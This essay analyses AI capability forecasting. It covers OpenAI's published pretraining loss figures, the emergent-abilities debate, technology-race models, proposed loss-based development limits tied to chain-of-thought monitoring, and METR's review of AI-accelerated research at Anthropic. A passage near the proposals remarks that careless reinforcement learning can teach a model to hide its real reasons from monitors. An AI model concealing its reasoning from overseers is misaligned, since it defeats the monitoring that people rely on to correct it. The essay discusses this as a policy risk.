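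Loss on a company's code means little to a regulator, but OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A computer checks each program that the model writes by running it. The researchers fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

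Suppose a small model passes 10 per cent of the time on some group of problems, so the negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is 2.3. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts that number by a third, a thousandfold increase lowers it to 0.68, which corresponds to a pass rate of 51 per cent. A forecaster who had seen only the small model could then predict that the larger one would be fairly good at programming.

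OpenAI could make this prediction for only some of the problems. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the group that OpenAI showed in its report. OpenAI described its predictions for the other groups as almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method fails on the hardest problems because a model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm to extrapolate. An overseer faces the same difficulty with any ability that today's models lack completely.

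Performance on other tasks did not follow the trend. In one, called hindsight neglect, the model has to say whether someone who won a bet with bad odds was right to take it. OpenAI's models, up to and including GPT-3.5, had done worse on this task as they got larger. GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly, though anyone who extended that pattern would have expected it to do worst.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

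Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. The GPT-3 family could barely do simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when accuracy jumped. On a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, but Google's PaLM, trained with about five times as much compute, scored above chance.

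Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect ten-token answer counts, its score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent, which looks like a sudden ability. With credit for each correct token, the average score would rise steadily from five to seven to nine out of ten. When Schaeffer et al. gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps in the GPT-3 family largely disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one that requires an exact match.

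Gradual improvement on tests that give partial credit is less reassuring for overseers than it sounds, because the harms they worry about are often all-or-nothing. An intruder either gets into a bank's network or doesn't, and a proof with one false step isn't a proof. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof in about 2 per cent of attempts. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 37 per cent. Accuracy per step improves gradually, but people outside the company see a model that couldn't do something and then a model that can. They could have used partial credit to foresee the change only if somebody had already thought of the task and knew the correct steps, which nobody does for an open mathematical problem.

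Scoring rules don't explain every jump either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on different amounts of data and compared them by loss. Models with the same loss got similar test scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose above the level of guessing only once the loss fell to about 2.2, even under gradual scoring rules. They measured loss on different text from the text OpenAI used, so 2.2 can't be compared with OpenAI's figures. This supports the idea that an ability can have a threshold in loss, but they identified the thresholds from models they had already tested.

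Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. It will choose correctly if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.5, although its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. The probabilities of wrong answers change as models grow, and a scaling law for loss on the correct answer does not predict them.

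Outsiders have had some success predicting capabilities without internal data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying measures of capability. It used these to predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests.

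*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways of forecasting benchmark scores. A forecaster can predict a score directly from training compute or release date, or first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The two-step method predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was a bit too high, but respectable for one made a year ahead from public data.

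The dispute has narrowed in practice. Forecasters can often estimate when a later model will do well on a test if current models already score above zero on it. No method identifies abilities that nobody has yet written a test for, and OpenAI's November 2026 figures did not change that.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an unreleased internal model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the figures use natural logarithms, so their exponentials give the perplexities in the table below. The fourth column gives the typical (geometric average) probability that each model assigned to the correct token.

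| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

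The differences in loss look tiny for such large changes in ability. This may be partly because most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second use of a variable's name. Suppose that four-fifths of the tokens add almost nothing to a model's loss, and the remaining fifth, harder ones that depend on what the program does, account for nearly all of it. If the average loss then falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the model's typical probability of guessing a hard token correctly doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent.

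Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, as OpenAI acknowledges. As models approach that floor, smaller falls in loss should correspond to larger gains in ability. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 17 per cent if it is 0.40. An outsider who sees the loss fall therefore can't tell how big an improvement it is.

Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI could foresee little from the numbers, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. A commenter quoted in LessWrong's discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* pointed out that GPT-3's new abilities were also completely unpredicted and that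 perplexity on a standard test text did not measure them.

OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do, and there are just three matches. Other things also changed between these models, including their later training, so the loss of 0.76 may explain less of the mathematical results than the table implies. OpenAI made only one forecast in the series beforehand, for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and it is so general that almost any impressive model would confirm it. Before reaching 0.70, OpenAI could make the forecast testable by publishing a list of tasks and the success rate it expects on each from a model at that level.

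### Better models at nearly the same loss

OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' log-perplexity and found that it fell by only about 0.022 a year until February 2026. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 0.06 between the two releases.

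Models have improved a lot on the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 about 152. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up at roughly the same time as reasoning models arrived and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. A regulator who watched only pretraining loss would have seen very little change while developers were teaching models to reason at length.

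Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity, but he argues that pretraining creates abilities and later training brings them out. On this view, GPT-4's loss indicated a potential for reasoning, which OpenAI then turned into o1. That may well be right, but o1 came out 18 months after GPT-4. It is hard to act on a warning that a model has valuable abilities that someone may or may not find a way to use within two years.

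A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression. According to the business news site PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind make the more general point that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate. A model can be very good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

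The years when pretraining compute stayed flat are a test of what outsiders can work out for themselves. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by recent large training runs. The following year, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm those reports. However, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that many people in the industry expected only a pause. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a run a hundred times larger than the last one, and reinforcement learning was for the moment a cheaper way to improve its models. Researchers at Epoch AI expected pretraining compute to grow again with GPT-6.

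If OpenAI had published its losses throughout 2025, outsiders would have known that pretraining gains had slowed. But anyone who extended the trend would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 during 2026, and from February the losses fell at a rate of 0.156 a year. People who had asked why progress had slowed, and whether those reasons would last, had better grounds for expecting a change than they could have got from the loss curve.

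### The test text and the tokenizer

OpenAI's test code is a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Models are unlikely to have memorised private code from the internet, and keeping it fixed lets the company compare old models with new ones. But a developer can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the mundane adjustments that may produce some pretraining gains. Pachocki acknowledges that GPT-2's and GPT-3's performance on code would be a poor guide to their general ability, given what OpenAI trained them on. A biosecurity agency would learn more from a model's loss on virology papers than from its loss on OpenAI's software.

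Comparing results across companies is harder still, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token is higher even if the model is just as good. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which covers 19 models tested on Wikipedia text, finds that differences in tokenization can shift perplexity by up to 21.6 per cent. By comparison, perplexity fell by 14 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4 to the 0.76 model.

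The usual correction is to report bits per byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, about one English letter, and its size doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The conversion is

bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 12,000 bytes of text.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 3,000 | 2,400 |
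| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total, in bits | 3,462 | 3,289 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.274 |

Company A has the lower loss per token, but company B has the better model because it needs fewer bits to encode the same text. This comparison works only if both companies use the same text.

Tokenizers may distort OpenAI's series as well. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that it had not corrected the figures for the change. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference would have hidden more than two years of progress at the slow rate, so the models may have improved more during the flat stretch than the figures suggest.

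The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI has acknowledged that the test set is small, which makes this more plausible. Still, all the models had to predict the same text, so an unrepresentative sample would probably shift their scores in much the same direction. A change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain why losses fell so steeply in 2026. Measurement could explain that drop only if OpenAI changed something else about how it measured losses, or if the new models were unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code in particular. Losses on a second text would help show whether the curve's shape is an artifact.

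Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-Base-2 model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given its permission, and the figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. The gap between 0.819 and 0.76 equals about four and a half months of OpenAI's progress at its 2026 rate.

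Outsiders also know roughly how much compute Microsoft used, because Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that it pretrained the model on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against it. But few companies could copy Microsoft's arrangement. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and Suleyman called its access to the test set a special case. He expects other comparisons may need bits per byte and different test sets.

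Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-led the 2020 scaling-law study, presented it alongside OpenAI's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both curves show loss falling over time. Until the two companies report bits per byte on a common text, outsiders can learn more from when each curve bends than from which one is lower.

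Pachocki also wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. Such limits would give developers a reason to make their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly. If one token in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability of one in a million, its average loss would rise by about 0.07, nearly half the gap between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model.

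### How much warning a loss curve gives

Cotra and colleagues' main finding is that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. METR's review of Anthropic, which used different data, also found faster progress there. The exact ratio is uncertain because the loss series covers 13 models and the fit leaves out the internal one. Readers can still see the change of pace without any fitting, but they could not have seen it in the public information about pretraining available in 2025.

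The cause of the acceleration is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then released two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

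The average rate fits gw's explanation fairly well. If OpenAI reached 0.76 in about September 2026, its loss had fallen by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4's release. That is 0.043 a year, about twice the slow rate and little more than a quarter of the fast one. The curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog if it was mainly catching up, but should stay steep or get steeper if AI is increasingly doing the research. The two explanations give very different estimates of when OpenAI will reach the levels at which Pachocki expects new abilities.

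| Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.043 (average since GPT-4) | 17 months | 22 months |
| 0.022 (until February 2026) | 33 months | 44 months |

It is prudent to plan for the fast rate, and OpenAI may already be closer than these figures imply, since its chart includes an unreleased internal model. Outsiders need the figures promptly for them to serve as a warning. A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, and Kaplan says that it can forecast at that point, before reinforcement learning begins, how strong the model will be. An overseer who received the loss figure then would have the rest of training to prepare, while one who read it after the model's release would be warned only about the next model.

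A regulator can use such a warning to decide how much testing to demand and how soon. If loss is falling seven times as fast as before, safety reviews need to happen more than once a year. A company about to enter a range it considers dangerous should probably restrict access to the new model at first. Neither measure requires knowing what the model will be good at.

Other preparations require knowing which capability is coming. In early December 2026, less than two weeks after Raschka discussed OpenAI's loss curve, *AI #197* reported that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The details were not yet clear, but Mowshowitz took the episode as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering. A bank that had studied the curve in November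 would have had good reason to expect something new, but not to start by replacing its encryption.

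## Whether revealing progress calms or sharpens the race

Rivals can use a developer's progress figures to judge how far ahead or behind they are, even though they can't copy its methods from the figures. A company that learns it is only slightly behind may skip safety tests to get ahead. A company that had overestimated its competitors may find it has time to do the tests.

Historical precedents suggest that revealing progress can either calm a race or sharpen it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that the United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. By contrast, President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the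 Soviet Union publicly showed that it was ahead by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States put its own satellite into orbit in January 1958, after a failed attempt in December.

### A race in which the highest score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the problem into a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

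c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With no enmity, it doesn't mind who wins. With full enmity (e = 1), it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

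Suppose two teams with full enmity both know that one of them is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with any level below 0.2. Winning at 0.19 is worth 0.19 to the follower and losing is worth nothing, so it takes the risk. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3. The follower could then tie only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain if it won. The leader therefore wins at 0.3, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

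In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the follower divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 0.5, the follower has less to lose from a rival's success than at full enmity, so a leader ahead by 0.3 could maintain a safety level of 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know when they choose. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to what a team can gain by dropping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

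| What each team knows | Full enmity, µ = 2 | Full enmity, µ = 1 | Half enmity, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger. This holds for the first row, where teams have the least information and the race is always safest. At full enmity, public information is also at least as dangerous as private information. But when enmity is lower and skill matters less, public information can be safer than private information, as in the last column.

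The second and third rows differ because different teams take risks in each. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when its rivals are weak too. Once capabilities are public, strong teams also cut precautions if they are close in capability. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak. Extra competitors make public information even more dangerous, and with five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the first column rises to 67 per cent.

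A developer that measures its own loss can't go back to the first row, where no team knows its own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route led there. Scaling laws have since removed some of that ignorance. A developer that publishes its progress today moves its competitors from the second row, where each team knows only its own capability, towards the third, where each team knows everyone's.

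### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this game but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, every team has an equal chance of winning, whatever the teams do. As m grows, a small lead comes closer to guaranteeing victory.

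Each team must now weigh a slightly better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster if it wins. For two teams with full enmity that know they are equally capable, the best safety level is 2/m, capped at 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level that equal teams choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | 67% |
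| 20 | 88% | 0.10 | 90% |

In the earlier example, where one team leads by 0.3, the chance of disaster at m = 2 is about 6 per cent instead of 70 per cent, because cutting corners gains too little to be worth the risk. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the 0.3 that Armstrong and colleagues found.

Luck also makes secrecy more dangerous. When the highest score always wins, a weak team that takes risks can't beat a strong and careful one, so its recklessness often does no harm. When luck also affects the result, the weak team can win by taking risks, and it has more reason to take them if it doesn't know how far behind it is. If capabilities were public, it would see that it had little chance and take more care. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information until m reaches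 about 6, and less dangerous after that.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers must search widely for ideas that work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. Scaling laws should raise it, because a company can calculate how much extra computing power will improve its models. But OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years and then sped up sharply, which suggests that effort doesn't reliably turn into a lead. If AI systems did most of the research, a small lead might grow by itself and m could be much higher. So publishing progress figures is more likely to calm competitors now than just before research is automated, when regulators would most want to see them.

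Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap between rivals. Sputnik is their example of a close, public race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up, though they also receive help with civilian nuclear power and risk retaliation if they cheat. These cases are weak evidence for the theory because they were chosen to fit it.

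The fourth case is still useful for judging loss figures. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as private information, because the Soviet leaders never backed up their claims. A developer that published an impressive loss nobody could check might alarm its rivals in the same way.

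### What the race models leave out

Both models assume that public figures are accurate and that all teams publish them at the same time. But when OpenAI published its losses, it gave competitors information about itself and learned nothing about them in return. Neither model includes a government that might act on the figures. Both also assume that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If customers or regulators reward careful companies, some precautions will help a company win.

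In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the earlier model. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own. In one extension of their model, the losing team's precautions also affect the outcome, because AI companies can cause accidents without winning the race. Each team then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the overall risk rises.

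The teams in both models also can't make agreements and aren't inspected. Armstrong and colleagues suggest in passing that teams which trust each other could agree to avoid a race to the bottom, but acknowledge that secrecy makes such trust harder to build. Secrecy may therefore lower the risk within their game while preventing the agreements that would be the best way to avoid the race.

*The IAEA Solution* analyses agreements in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. These agreements can hold without an outside enforcer. But when leadership is very valuable, whether they hold depends on the size of the gap between the two sides, so both have a reason to want reliable figures on it.

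### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants to use loss figures for a different kind of agreement. In the post that accompanied OpenAI's figures, which The Vanguard USA (2026) dates to 22 November, he proposed that developers commit not to go beyond a set limit, based on loss and other measurements, until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. Developers would define that improvement in advance as a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, where people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow the first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no number for the first limit and no date.

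Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the test for passing the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the models. Monitoring has become harder as the models have improved. They also complained that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

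A company that stops at the limit benefits much less if a rival carries on, though it gives up just as much. It therefore needs the rival to disclose its pretraining losses as well as promise to stop. The figures have to include unreleased models, because a company could otherwise cross the limit in private and use the new model for research. Loss is a convenient measure because developers track it throughout pretraining and can stop a run as it nears the limit.

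The figures also have to be comparable. A limit on loss per token would be looser for a company with longer tokens, so the parties would have to set the limit in bits per byte. They would also have to agree on a test text and let an inspector check that nobody had trained on it.

Zvi Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its losses, even if outsiders can't yet compare them across companies, because he mainly wants to see how fast each one is improving. That would be enough for a forecaster, but a company couldn't use it to determine whether a competitor had crossed a common limit.

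A loss limit would probably have to include Chinese developers. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He was criticising a plan by Dario Amodei that relies mainly on American law, but a loss limit that only American companies followed would have the same weakness.

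### Who has answered

Microsoft was the first large developer to follow OpenAI. When Mustafa Suleyman published its figure, he said the company fully supported OpenAI's transparency and was committed to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set, but he did not promise to stop at any particular loss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called log-perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was not sure it was exactly the right measure but thought it a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

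When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, he said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he wrote that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks that any complete system would need to mitigate. He also stressed that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

Four days earlier, Amodei had called for a law that would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safety measures had improved to match. A qualified government agency would set the levels. He suggested no values, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes, but his plan has an enforcer. By contrast, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says that OpenAI has not explained what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

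Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had apparently not replied in public by 4 December, though twelve days without a reply does not amount to a refusal. Hindustan Times also raises the question of whether developers of open-weight models would accept a common limit. A developer far behind the frontier could sign without immediately giving up much, but its commitment would have little value until it came close to the limit.

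### Racing to the limit or around it

Companies may treat any loss short of a published limit as safe and hurry to reach the limit. Any such limit would also be partly a guess, since nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

A limit would also give followers time to catch up with the leaders. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, two teams with full enmity and no gap between them abandon all precautions, so the most dangerous moment might come when the limit was lifted. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Pachocki's successive limits would reduce this danger if developers agreed on each new limit before passing the old one.

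Companies might also start racing to improve monitoring, which would be more useful. If those at the limit can't continue until monitoring improves, they have a commercial reason to pay for research on it. But they would be tempted to declare the milestone met too early, so somebody other than the developers should decide when it has been met.

A harder problem is that companies can improve their models outside pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half of what matters. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss of 0.80 on OpenAI's test code, the limit would have allowed every reasoning model that OpenAI released up to GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to spend more on reinforcement learning. Careless reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide its real reasons, so a rule meant to gain time for monitoring could make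 monitoring harder.

Combining loss with other tests, as Pachocki suggests, would cover some of those gains. Amodei's plan includes another kind of limit that does not require companies to compare their losses. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Regulators would need to define "much more capable", but they could enforce most of the rule with dates and usage records.

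Somebody would still have to check the dates of a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point about Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would let them check the dates and the losses.

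## What the public learned from METR's confidential review of Anthropic

METR has already had much of the access that Amodei wants the law to require. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The worry is that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors.

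According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up met the reviewers often, collected data for them and commented on their analysis.

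The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic decided that information was too sensitive to share even with METR. METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic chose which non-public information to remove before publication.

### What METR found

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

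The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025, the company's models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Across that interval, a year's gains equalled between 18 and nearly 34 months of progress at the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but it had been adding compute before October 2025 too, and steady growth can't explain a change of pace. METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely because returns to research tend to diminish and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Without faster compute growth, other inputs would have to grow a great deal.

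Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their pace requires effective compute to grow 12², or 144 times, a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, methods have to supply a factor of 36 instead of three. Repeating this calculation with Anthropic's real figures would help a forecaster judge whether such a pace could last, but Anthropic regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

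METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI raises the pace by about two-thirds.

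Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

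The twelvefold and twofold figures could still both be right. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the remaining 45 per cent takes as long as before, the whole job takes half the time. A large experiment, for example, takes just as long to run however quickly somebody wrote the code. METR was told that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions alone, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

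METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. That understanding might well have changed again if the review had run another month.

METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate for that period were 20 per cent higher, the acceleration since October 2025 would be 1.6 times instead of 1.9. The estimate could be too low because some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes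 grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Why the acceleration was hard to see

Anthropic's strongest models were not on sale. METR's data included three of them, which the public report calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

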